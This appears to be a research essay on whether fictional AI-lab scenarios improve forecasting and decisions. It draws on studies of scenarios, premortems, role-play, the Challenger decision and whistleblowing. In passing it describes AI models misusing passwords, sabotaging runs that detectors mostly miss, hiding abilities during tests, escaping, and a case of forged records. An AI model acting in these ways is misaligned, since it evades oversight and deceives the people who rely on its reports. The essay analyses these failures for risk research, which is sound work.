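Many later experiments point the same way. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reviews studies of politics, sport, social theories and people's predictions about themselves. In one of the earliest, participants read a psychiatric patient's history and explained why the patient might later have done something specific, such as joining a charitable cause or committing suicide. They came to think the event more likely, even though they knew the researchers had made it up. In another, explaining a theory made people more confident in it, and the effect was still present a week later.

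Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, suggests that people become more confident in an event when they imagine or explain it because they temporarily assume it is true and check how well it fits what they know. Meanwhile, they neglect the alternatives, and some of the added confidence remains afterwards. An author who follows Kokotajlo's method of taking each year as given while writing the next does this for weeks. The method may produce a more coherent story but also leave the author too confident in it.

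Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman and colleagues, students read about an invented disease, and some also imagined having it. The description listed either familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, or symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the familiar symptoms made the disease seem likelier. Students who struggled to imagine the other symptoms thought they were less likely to catch the disease than students who had only read the description. Hirt and Markman cite this work as support for the idea that people judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can construct a path to it.

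This is a problem for anyone who tests a claim about AI by trying to write a story about it, as AI Impacts proposed. Writers who struggle to find a believable path may lower their estimate more than they should. A spy copying a file is much easier to picture than a model that reasons in lists of 16,384 numbers, or a gradual decline in the quality of safety tests across thirty teams. People who learn about labs from stories may therefore worry too much about spies and too little about declining safety tests.

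Whether a story makes a claim seem more or less likely also depends on whose story is easy to imagine. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments in which mock jurors considered a DNA match between a defendant and a murder scene. The jurors gave more weight to the claim that the match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people who would also match. A lab's lawyer could use the same effect after an accident by describing three innocent employees whose logs looked just as suspicious.

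Imagination can also improve judgement. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* reports that pairing facts with imagined consequences improved people's perception of the risks during the Covid pandemic. But infections were common enough for scientists to measure the danger, so they had facts to pair with the story and a way to tell whether people's estimates had improved. Nobody has a comparable measurement of the risk of a catastrophe at an AI lab.

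### Experts imagine the end of Canada

Businesses hire scenario consultants partly to reduce overconfidence, on the theory that people who imagine many futures will be less sure of any one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this by having political experts work through scenarios about Japan's economy and the breakup of Canada, and described the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment*. The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the findings on Econlib (2006).

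Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one outcome must occur. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. Experts found each path more believable as they considered it, such as Quebec seceding and Alberta growing closer to the United States, without lowering the probabilities of the others. As Tetlock puts it, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus."

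Tetlock had found that "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas, usually predict better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. In this exercise, the foxes who specialised in the subject did worst. The hedgehogs dismissed the odd scenarios and kept their probabilities low. This should worry people who study AI risk, because the experts most willing to take unfamiliar possibilities seriously were the easiest to mislead.

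The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their estimates for events that never happened. This is weaker evidence against scenarios than the 158% total, which is wrong whatever happens. Canada stayed together, so the hedgehogs who dismissed dramatic predictions looked wise. An exercise held shortly before a real collapse might have made them look foolish.

Adding up the probabilities is an easy way to check for overestimates. Suppose an analyst who has read a lot of scenarios considers what will cause the first serious accident at an AI lab, and gives a rogue model 50%, stolen weights 40%, an employee's mistake 40% and everything else 28%. These add up to 158%, so at least one is too high. The total doesn't show which one, and shrinking them all in proportion may still leave the analyst with bad estimates.

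A later experiment by Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues (2014), reported in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, suggests that training can make scenarios useful. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to no training or to about 45 minutes of either scenario or probability training. Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and use decision trees, but also warned them about incoherent stories and probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to look at how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. The volunteers then predicted real political events, and the researchers graded their forecasts with Brier scores, which range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible).

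Over the first year, people with scenario training were modestly more accurate than people with no training, and people with probability training were modestly more accurate still. In the first week of a question, people working alone averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training (lower is better). In the middle two weeks, the untrained and scenario groups both averaged 0.40, while the probability group averaged 0.36. Because the scenario training combined imagination with warnings about its dangers, the results don't show which part helped. They do show that people can practise imagining futures without becoming less accurate, at least on questions resolved within a few months.

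### Can readers treat a story as an example?

A scenario writer can accept all of this and reply that a detailed path is an example rather than a prediction, and that calling it improbable is no objection because every specific path is improbable. Tversky and Kahneman partly agree. They write that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but are highly misleading as the main tool for judging probability.

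They also explain why a sensible person might prefer to give detail. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% is less likely to be right than one of between 3% and 12%, but it may be more useful. Similarly, a scenario in which a lab excludes internal use from its agreement with a government is much less likely to be true than the warning that "something may go wrong with oversight", but only the scenario describes a problem specific enough for an official to fix.

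The reply works only if readers treat the story as an example, and the evidence on that is mixed. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, gave students stories that contained false statements about the world, and the students later relied on some of them. Warning the students that fiction contains errors didn't help, and neither did making the stories easier to read. Having them press a key whenever they noticed an error helped somewhat, but they still picked up some of the false statements. This supports Yudkowsky's doubts about disclaimers, although learning a false fact isn't the same as overestimating a risk. Readers of a lab story are probably more vulnerable than the students, since they seldom know enough about labs to notice errors.

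However, the study *Amazing but true* suggests that readers rely more on stories presented as fact than on those presented as fiction when they update their beliefs about the world. Readers of *The Company Man*, which nobody presents as a forecast, should therefore be less likely than readers of a scenario forecast to overestimate the chance of failure.

Authors could improve a scenario by printing a probability beside it, but the story may still affect how readers interpret the number. Flugstad and Windschitl gave people a doctor's estimate of the probability of a surgical outcome, along with the doctor's reasons. People who read positive reasons were more optimistic than those who read negative reasons, even though the estimate was the same. A disaster given a 15% probability on the cover might therefore feel much likelier than that to someone who has read fifty pages about how it happens.

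A second story would probably do more, since Hirt and Markman found that people judged more accurately after explaining two outcomes instead of one. The second outcome didn't have to be the opposite of the first, but it had to be plausible. Explaining it apparently led people to think of further possibilities by themselves. AI 2027 only partly provides this kind of alternative, because its two endings share everything up to the committee's vote, and the crisis has already begun in both. A better companion might be a story in which progress slows in 2027, or one in which an auditor finds the problem in March.

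Authors could also test their own readers by asking, before and after the story, how many of 100 labs like the one described would suffer the failure by any route, and how many would suffer it in exactly the way the story describes. A reader whose second number is larger has committed the conjunction fallacy. If only the first number rises, the author should ask the reader why. The added worry may be justified if the reader can name a weakness they hadn't considered, but probably isn't if they can only retell the plot.

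## Do stories help people notice failures they would otherwise miss?

An AI lab's list of risks might include "insufficient oversight of models used internally". Few people would object to that entry or learn much from it. Suppose a writer turns it into a story where an engineer notices, on a Friday evening, that a model is using another team's password. The writer has to decide whether the engineer knows this is forbidden, who can stop the model while the head of security is on a plane, and whether whoever can stop it wants to explain a delayed launch on Monday. If nobody has the authority to stop the model, the writer has found a gap that was easy to miss in the list.

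The main reason to expect stories to help is that a specific situation prompts readers to ask who knows what, who decides, and what the people involved want. People who make this argument often don't distinguish between listing more failures, better estimating how likely they are, and making better decisions. A team could think of twenty new failure modes without getting better at judging which are likely or changing its launch date.

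### A story with only an ending

Researchers have tested part of this idea with the premortem, an exercise in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it. In the National Weather Service's *The Pre‐Mortem*, a handout taken from one of Klein's books, the leader claims to see in a crystal ball that the plan was a total, embarrassing disaster, but can't see the reason. In Collins's *The premortem*, each member then writes down every cause they can think of, including ones they would normally leave out to be polite. They take turns reading one cause aloud, starting with the project manager, who later uses the full list to strengthen the plan.

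In a premortem, the leader tells the team to imagine that their project has failed, and the team comes up with explanations of how it happened. A scenario forecast describes one long path to a disaster, while a premortem produces perhaps a dozen short ones, so the team should be less likely to mistake any of them for the only way to fail.

Some of what comes out in a premortem is already known to someone in the room. McDermott (2023) recalls a 2022 conference class where Klein handed out the agenda and asked for comments. McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events but explained them away, and nobody spoke, which turned out to be part of the lesson. In a military project Klein describes, a team member who had been quiet used the premortem to point out that the software wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would help but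 had been reluctant to mention it.

Explaining an imaginary failure lets people raise problems with a plan without seeming to attack it or its author. This benefit depends on colleagues doing the exercise together. An engineer who reads *You're Absolutely Right* at home may recognise a weakness in their own lab and still not mention it at work.

### Thirty per cent more reasons

According to Collins, a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. The researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein cited no other research in an influential 2007 article, but made a stronger claim, that imagining an event has already happened improves "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes"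 by 30%. Admirers of the premortem often say that the method makes people 30% better at predicting what will go wrong, a figure that also comes from this experiment.

A team that lists thirteen reasons instead of ten would match this result even if the extra three were absurd. The experiment also compared an event described as certain with one described as possible. It did not compare a detailed story with an abstract list. It therefore supports telling a team that its launch has failed, but it doesn't show that adding story details, such as a character, a date or an argument with the chief executive, helps.

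Better evidence comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, which Collins also describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to replace a torpedo's contact fuse with one that would set it off near its target. A panel of senior academics, who didn't know which technique each team had used, scored the risks for creativity and plausibility.

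The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both, and suggested more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at finding rare, serious problems that people had missed in the real case behind the scenario. This is fairly good evidence that a premortem can help people notice important failures, because the panel could compare the answers with what had actually happened. But the 101 participants formed at most 25 teams, and all of them worked on the same torpedo scenario. The experiment also doesn't show that a premortem would beat a checklist written by an experienced investigator of torpedo failures.

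### Lower confidence and better probabilities

Premortems also make people less confident in their plans. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Some did a premortem, while others used one of several other methods, such as listing the plan's pros and cons. The premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

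*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) describes a smaller experiment about a university's plan to require everyone to change their email password within five days of a possible security breach. Among 53 students, those who did a premortem, which meant imagining that the plan had failed, lost more confidence than those who imagined that it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. The difference was large, about 0.8 standard deviations, but with so few students the true size could be quite different. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem in a group lowered confidence no more than doing it alone.

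Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) proposes a better standard, calibration, in which people's confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose a premortem takes a manager from 90% sure that a launch will be safe to 60% sure. The manager's judgement has improved if about 60 in every 100 such launches are safe, but it has become much worse if 95 are. The students judged plans on paper, so nobody could check whether their judgement had improved or worsened. A longer list can also make estimates worse, as it did for Tetlock's experts on Canada.

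Premortems can also change what people blame for failure. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) ran three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure lowered their confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But they blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, than on their own skill or effort. They were also no more likely to act to improve their results.

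These people were working alone on personal goals, and a team may be less forgiving of its members' excuses. Still, a lab's premortem could easily fill up with Chinese spies, reckless competitors and slow regulators. Those may be real dangers, but the team has more control over its own decisions, such as letting a model work overnight unsupervised. A leader could ask everyone to include at least two failures that start with the team's own choices.

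### Acting out the conflict

The best evidence that any kind of story improves predictions comes from role-play. In the late 1990s, executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, played the managers of rival firms to predict how those firms would behave in a new market. They ignored the results because they differed so much from what they had expected. A manager later said that the exercise had correctly predicted what happened, and that the company suffered for ignoring it.

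*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) uses this anecdote to introduce a proper test. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, took real conflicts, disguised most of them, and compared ways of predicting what the parties had decided. One was a pay dispute between nurses and their managers. Role-players formed groups of five, with two people for each side and a mediator. They wore name badges, introduced themselves in character, and negotiated until they reached an agreement or ran out of time. They then matched their result to a decision on a list. Other people read the same material and, without role-playing, picked the decision they thought most likely.

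Three years later, Green (2005) used five of the original conflicts and three new ones in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, where "chance" means picking at random from the list.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Students' role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
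| Artists and the Dutch government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners, over pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker and supermarkets, over selling its goods | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company and the rival it wanted to buy | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers at a steel company, over building new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee and her manager, over her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
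| Iraq and Syria, over water from the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and their managers, over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-playing students were correct roughly twice as often as game theorists, who study strategic decisions. Few people expected this. When Green asked 77 academics, managers, police educators and others to guess the results beforehand, their median estimates were that game theorists would be right 50% of the time and role-players 40%. The most common result from each set of role-plays was right in seven of the eight conflicts.

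Role-play can also draw attention to a failure that people would otherwise dismiss. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) describes a royalty negotiation between a forecasting institute and the publisher of its journal. People using their own judgement put the chance that the contract would be cancelled at 12%, while role-play gave 42%. The parties cancelled it, at a substantial loss to both. One case proves little, but a 42% chance would have been a good reason to prepare for a cancellation even if the parties had reached agreement.

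### Did Green pick the right conflicts?

Researchers may choose conflicts because their outcomes were surprising, which would make ordinary judgement look worse in these tests than it does in daily life. To check this, Armstrong compared conflicts that people found easy to predict with ones they found hard. Role-play reduced errors by about half in both groups. Leaving out each conflict in turn also made little difference, and role-play was still right between 56% and 69% of the time.

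These checks are useful, but they can't show that the conflicts were typical. Armstrong was Green's collaborator and had supplied four of the original six conflicts. One of these was between the board of the drug company Upjohn and consumers of its drug Panalba. Armstrong excluded it from the later results because nobody played the consumers, so the two sides never interacted. That was a reasonable rule, and Armstrong had argued before that role-play works best when it simulates interaction. But the game theorists had done better than the role-players on that conflict, and excluding it lowered the game theorists' average from 37% to 28%.

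The Panalba case is the closest match to a lab's board deciding what to do about a dangerous product. Only 34% of people who read about it predicted the board's decision, while 76% of role-plays ended in that decision. The case is weaker evidence than those figures make it look, because Armstrong had invented details to emphasise how extreme it was.

Other critics had suggested that game theorists might do better on different kinds of conflict. Green chose the three new conflicts to suit game theorists, and their average rose to 39% on these, still well behind role-play at 63%. Green accepted that eight conflicts are a small sample and couldn't show that they were representative. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, a reply to the critics, Green invited advocates of game theory to repeat the research themselves. Until someone without a stake in role-play does that, the exact figures deserve some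 caution, but role-play did better in all eight conflicts, and by a wide margin in most.

### Imagining the other side

Most writers of lab stories imagine alone what an executive, a tester or a spy would do, rather than acting the story out. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, tested something close to this by asking people to imagine being each party in nine conflicts and predict the outcome. Second-year university students were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, 31%, compared with 28% for chance. When groups acted out the roles, 60% of predictions were correct.

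The explanation may be that a person imagining both sides of an argument controls how each side answers, whereas a player in a group has to deal with an opponent who interrupts, takes offence or refuses an offer that seemed generous. Green and Armstrong's result counts against treating a short story as a forecast of how people at a lab would behave. A writer may ask good questions about who knows what and who decides, but answer them little better than by guessing.

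The two 6–4 votes in *AI 2027* are a difficult case, because the scenario drew on tabletop exercises but the votes themselves were scripted. In Intelligence Rising, teams with opposing aims bargain with one another, so its negotiations are more like Green's role-plays, though nobody can yet compare them with the outcome of a real race.

### Do scenarios lead to better decisions?

Contact Energy's executives had a good forecast and didn't use it, so a method can improve predictions without improving decisions. Scenario planners usually promise better decisions. Phadnis and colleagues (2015) found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, and all three used students. Schoemaker (1993) and Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) both tested scenario planning's effect on confidence and reached conflicting conclusions.

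The other study, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013), tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described in different words. For example, a manager might approve a model that passes 95% of its safety tests but reject one that fails 5%. Scenario planning reduced this bias, and it improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. But as Phadnis and colleagues point out, the students reported the quality of their own decisions. People who have just spent a long time on an elaborate method have some reason to think it worked. The reduction in framing bias is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the students' assessment of their own decisions.

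Phadnis and colleagues ran three experiments with professionals who were planning transport infrastructure. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) describes how each participant judged a set of possible investments two to six days before a workshop, without having seen any scenarios, and judged them again at the workshop after working with scenarios. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long‐range Investment Decisions* reports that participants' confidence didn't rise or fall overall, but they became more favourable to an investment if it was useful in the scenario they had worked with, and less favourable if it wasn't. According to the MIT Sloan Management Review's summary, many choices changed dramatically, often towards more flexible options.

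Keeping options open is usually sensible when the future is unclear. It will take a long time to learn whether these choices were better, because roads and ports last for decades. The results suggest that whoever picks the scenario has a lot of influence over the decision. Lab executives who rehearse a theft may want to spend more on security, but they might have put the money into monitoring their own models if they had rehearsed an escape. A member of Congress who hears only one company's scenario is in a similar position. Using several scenarios with different causes would help if people compared the same investment across all of them.

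*Overcoming strategic persistence* offers more direct evidence about decisions. Participants played a strategy game over many rounds and had to abandon their original strategy to succeed. Those who analysed several scenarios were more likely to change, because the analysis helped them believe in a new strategy. How well this worked depended on how they had been doing before. The finding could matter to a lab whose old safety tests no longer work on new models. But the game was designed to require a change, and in a game that rewarded patience, the same analysis might have led players to give up a good strategy too early.

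Outside the laboratory, one study cited by Phadnis and colleagues found that companies using scenario planning grew faster, but this is a correlation, and prosperous companies can more easily afford workshops for their managers. Overall, there is much stronger evidence that scenarios change decisions than that they improve them.

### From students and managers to AI labs

Expertise mattered surprisingly little for predicting conflicts, so the use of students in many of these experiments may be less of a reason to doubt that they apply to the people who run AI labs. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. The students who role-played the nurses' dispute did well without having worked in a hospital or negotiated a pay deal.

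But they had a good briefing. One of the real negotiators had read Green's description of the dispute and considered it fair and accurate. A writer outside an AI lab seldom has such help, and a role-play based on a mistaken account of who can stop a training run may leave participants confident in a wrong answer. Lab staff could correct the briefing without taking part in the exercise or revealing much about their models.

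Green's participants also chose from a list that included something close to the real outcome. For six of the eight conflicts, Green or Armstrong compiled the list after the conflict was over. Anyone worried about a future failure at a lab has no such list, and the most important possibility may be one that nobody has thought of. The torpedo experiment is more relevant here because its teams had to come up with the risks themselves.

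Role-play is also much better suited to conflicts between people, such as a safety team that wants a delay and a chief executive who has promised a launch, than to questions about how a model would behave. The person playing the model can only guess how it works, so acting can't show whether a real one would hide its abilities during a test. If the plot depends on that guess, the players' later decisions may be realistic even if the crisis isn't.

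For most kinds of accident, people can also study past cases. Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found that forecasters who systematically compared a conflict with similar past ones were right 45% of the time, compared with about a third for experts without a formal method. Serious accidents at AI labs are still rare, so forecasters have few close comparisons. Stories are more useful when there is less other evidence, but readers then also have fewer ways to find out which stories are wrong.

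Even an inaccurate story might help staff recognise a real failure sooner. The LessWrong post *Scenario planning* argues that scenarios can prepare people by giving them early signs to watch for, and Klein thinks a premortem makes a team more alert once a project is under way. None of these experiments tested whether stories help people recognise failures sooner, but a lab could do so quite cheaply. It could ask half its teams to imagine that a model had misused somebody's password, and give the other half a written reminder of the rules. A month later, it could plant harmless signs of such misuse in every team's logs and see which teams reported them first.

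## Which parts of a lab story come from drama?

Writers of stories about AI labs often use dramatic conventions that are much older than AI: one person is to blame, another bravely speaks out, somebody hides the truth, everything depends on a single night, and the reader spots the warning long before the characters do. These conventions keep a plot going, which is hard to do with an employee who does the job well, for example by reporting a misused password the same afternoon they notice it. Research on how real organisations fail and how wrongdoing comes to light supports some of these conventions better than others.

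### The single culprit

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape from a booster rocket. The official inquiry and the press cast NASA managers as the villains, saying that they were worried about money and the launch schedule and had knowingly overruled engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters.

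The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent ten years on a history of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that NASA had made a disastrous mistake without anyone setting out to do wrong. She attributed this to the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs. *You're Absolutely Right* reports the same pattern at big tech companies.

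At NASA, this happened in a cycle. After a flight, engineers found a sign of danger, such as a seal that hot gas had scorched. NASA officially acknowledged the danger, reviewed the evidence, accepted the risk, and launched again. Engineers also tried to fix the problem, for example by adding heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

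At the next review, people compared the latest damage to the seals with the damage they had accepted last time, instead of with the original standard. NASA's standard went from cautious in 1977 to very risky by 1986 without NASA noticing, and no single meeting approved the whole change.

An AI lab could easily do the same. Suppose a model tries to reach a forbidden website in 1% of its runs, and the lab decides this is tolerable. If the rate rises by a fifth every month, reviewers see only a small increase each time over a level they have already accepted. After a year, the rate is almost 9% (1.2¹² is about 8.9). The lab could prevent this by also comparing each new figure with the first one.

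*You're Absolutely Right* has no villain. One of its safeguards could fail if Magma's staff measure each version of the tool against the previous one, because they could make ten changes of 0.4% without ever crossing the 0.5% threshold for reporting.

A story with a single culprit suggests that a lab should fire somebody. If Vaughan is right, that person's replacement would sit in the same reviews, make the same comparisons and probably reach the same decisions. But her explanation can excuse too much. Thiokol's engineers warned about the cold in the hours before the launch, and managers who could have waited for a warmer day went ahead. Even when an organisation has drifted for years, a few people may have had a clear chance to stop the disaster and not taken it.

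### The decisive night

On the evening before the Challenger launch, 34 people in three locations held a telephone conference because the overnight forecast was 22°F (−5.5°C), according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. The real event already had the elements of a strong drama: a deadline the next morning, engineers who were right, and seven lives that a postponement would probably have saved.

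However, NASA had accepted scorched seals many times over the years, so the engineers had to show why the damage would be worse this time, and they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers. Geraghty, in *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*, describes how faith in the backup seal turned a firm ban on launching below 53°F into a vague sense that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness," which made it harder for a manager to justify cancelling a launch.

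Even if the managers had postponed the launch, the shuttle would have flown with the same seals on the next mild day, and the same people might have had the same argument the following winter. Someone who studies only the telephone call will probably recommend giving engineers a veto, which is reasonable but helps only if the engineers still see the problem as a reason to use it.

Lab stories also concentrate on the last few hours. Magma's researcher starts forging records at 4:17 a.m., and in *The Company Man* Esther has one chance to press a key. Tabletop exercises have even more reason to do this, since players with two hours to spare will want a crisis. An organiser interested in drift could start with a routine review eighteen months before the crisis and ask the players to approve a small exception. In the final round, players who objected to a dangerous launch would have to explain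 why they had approved something similar earlier.

### The warning that everyone can see

The Challenger inquiry found that NASA's own records showed the danger of cold weather. Seals were damaged on all four earlier flights on which they were colder than 65°F, but on only three of the twenty warmer flights. On a call the night before the launch, people looked only at the flights with damage. These included both warm and cold days, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. Nobody on the call had made a chart that included the undamaged flights, which would have made the pattern clear.

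The reader of a story is like someone who sees the finished chart. The strange chain of thought at Magma is on the first page because the author selected it from everything happening at the company. The researcher would also have had forty other oddities to think about that week, most of them harmless. Vaughan found that NASA's culture played down unwelcome test results or explained them away. That was a serious fault, but it is hard to avoid completely in a place that produces surprising results every day.

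Suppose one in every 1,000 runs of a model involves sabotage, and a detector flags 90% of sabotage and 5% of harmless runs. Among 1,000 runs, it will flag about 50 harmless ones and usually the one involving sabotage, so a flagged run has less than a 2% chance of being sabotage. An employee may therefore have good reason to ignore a flag, but a lab that ignores all of them will miss the sabotage. *AI 2027* handles this uncertainty better than most stories because OpenBrain's detectors often give false alarms and its leaders have some grounds for doubt.

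Warnings are sometimes as plain in life as they are in fiction. Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers told NASA that the cold was dangerous. Fiction's plain warnings mislead mainly when a reader concludes that a competent lab would recognise the first sign of trouble. Staff are more likely to see the sign, discuss it and find a respectable reason to carry on.

### The lone whistleblower

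In *AI 2027*, one unnamed person gives the safety team's memo to a newspaper, and a secret project becomes a public scandal. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied all the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They concluded that detecting fraud depends on many kinds of people, including some with no official duty to look for it.

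In a 2007 draft, Dyck and colleagues calculated that employees revealed 19% of the frauds they studied, industry regulators 16%, and auditors and the media 14% each. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, revealed 6%. People with an explicit duty to find fraud discovered only 35% of the cases before Congress tightened the rules in 2002, and slightly more than half afterwards.

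Employees were the largest of these groups, so the convention has some basis. But about four in five frauds came to light in other ways, and a whistleblower usually needs someone to check and publish the story. The leaker in *AI 2027* needs the *New York Times*, and the scandal would probably fade without Congress's subpoenas. A lab story would be less exciting but closer to these findings if a utility company asked about a strange electricity bill, a journalist followed it up, and a regulator demanded the logs.

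Most employees also have good reasons to stay quiet. In a passage quoted in Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud* (2010), Dyck and colleagues write that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing." The exception is a type of lawsuit that lets a person who shows that a company cheated the government keep part of the money the government recovers. These rewards led people to expose more frauds without increasing frivolous lawsuits, and Dyck and colleagues suggest extending them to all corporate fraud.

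An employee who reveals that a lab's model is dangerous might get nothing under such a rule, because research can be dangerous without cheating anyone out of money. OpenBrain's employees could have a better case, since the company has a defence contract and falsely assures the President that its systems are fully obedient. If it made the same assurance to get paid, an employee who exposed it might be able to sue and collect a reward.

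The research has two limits when applied to labs. It covers only frauds that somebody exposed, and nobody knows how many remain hidden or who might have revealed them. Fraud also leaves traces outside a company, such as customers' accounts and suppliers' invoices, which journalists and regulators can follow, but when a model misbehaves inside a lab, the only traces may be in the lab's own logs. Employees may therefore matter more for exposing failures at AI labs than at the companies in this research, which would be worrying but would make the lone whistleblower a more accurate convention in lab stories.

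### The deliberate cover-up

Fraud involves deceiving somebody, so the same research is evidence that large companies sometimes hide the truth on purpose. In a particularly well-documented example, Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. American university researchers became suspicious after they measured the exhaust of cars on ordinary roads. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 to charges that included obstruction of justice, after employees had destroyed documents.

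A cover-up in a story isn't necessarily melodrama, since Volkswagen had a real one. The case also makes the fake reasoning at Magma easier to believe, because Volkswagen's engineers built something mainly to pass a test.

Outsiders can mistake other kinds of silence for a cover-up. Vaughan found that knowledge about the shuttle was spread across separate parts of NASA, and that people within each part tended to keep things to themselves. A senior official might truthfully deny knowing about a problem that dozens of engineers had discussed for years. NASA needed better ways to pass on bad news, whereas Volkswagen needed investigators who didn't believe what it told them.

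Investigators can look for actions that make little sense except as concealment, such as altering backups or giving an auditor and a manager different versions of the same record. A softened description or a missing paragraph is much weaker evidence of concealment. *You're Absolutely Right* includes both, starting with small edits and ending with forged records. Real organisations may go through similar stages, because people who have accepted a problem for long enough have to explain their own earlier decisions as well as the problem. A lab could remove some of the motive for concealment by promising not to punish staff for honest mistakes they report quickly.

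### How absorbing stories change beliefs

Experts on organisations can recognise these conventions and allow for them, but other readers may take them as information about how labs work, especially if they enjoy the story. Green and Brock studied this effect in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). They use "transportation" to mean being absorbed in a story, with vivid images, strong feelings and close attention.

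OnFiction (2014) describes research in which people read stories such as "Murder in the Mall", about a psychiatric patient who kills a girl called Katie. They rated statements about their experience, including whether they had "a vivid image of Katie". Readers who were more absorbed agreed more with beliefs that fitted the story and thought better of its main characters.

In a second experiment, with 69 people, highly absorbed readers found fewer false notes in the text. The readers most absorbed in a lab story may therefore be the least likely to notice and correct its mistakes, such as an employee having access that no employee would have. It is also possible that readers lose interest because they notice mistakes.

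Green and Brock's fourth experiment is more convincing about cause and effect. They gave 258 people different reading instructions, and those whose instructions made it harder to become absorbed held beliefs less in line with the story. Telling people whether a story was fact or fiction generally made no difference, contrary to the finding in *Amazing but true* that readers rely more on stories presented as fact. A label saying "this is not a forecast" may therefore help a little or not at all.

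Stories have a fairly small overall effect on beliefs. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined results from many experiments. Across 37 studies with 7,376 people, the correlation between encountering a story and holding beliefs that fitted it was 0.17, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of a group read a story, and half of the whole group ended up holding the story's belief, a correlation of 0.17 would mean that 58.5% of the readers held it, compared with 41.5% of the others.

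The correlation was 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, though only five studies measured behaviour. Braddock and Dillard also looked at whether it mattered if a story was fictional, and found mixed results.

Stories about AI labs may have less effect than these averages suggest. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which combined 25 studies with 9,330 people, reports a correlation of only 0.063. Audio and video stories had significant effects, but printed ones did not. This suggests that critics of fictional evidence should worry more about the video version of the Sable story than about the book. But health campaigns often ask people to give up something they enjoy, and it may be easier to change their minds about a company they have never visited.

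Stories can also teach people false facts, as they did in Marsh and Fazio's experiment. Marsh, Meade and Roediger had already found in *Learning Facts from Fiction* (2003) that readers often believed they had known the information before reading the story.

This is the most troubling result for lab stories. Someone who learns from a thriller that every lab has a single switch for turning off its models may later remember this as common knowledge and have no reason to check it. A member of Congress could base a law on it. The experiment used simple facts of this kind, so it doesn't show that readers absorb a whole theory of how companies fail.

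### The WarGames problem

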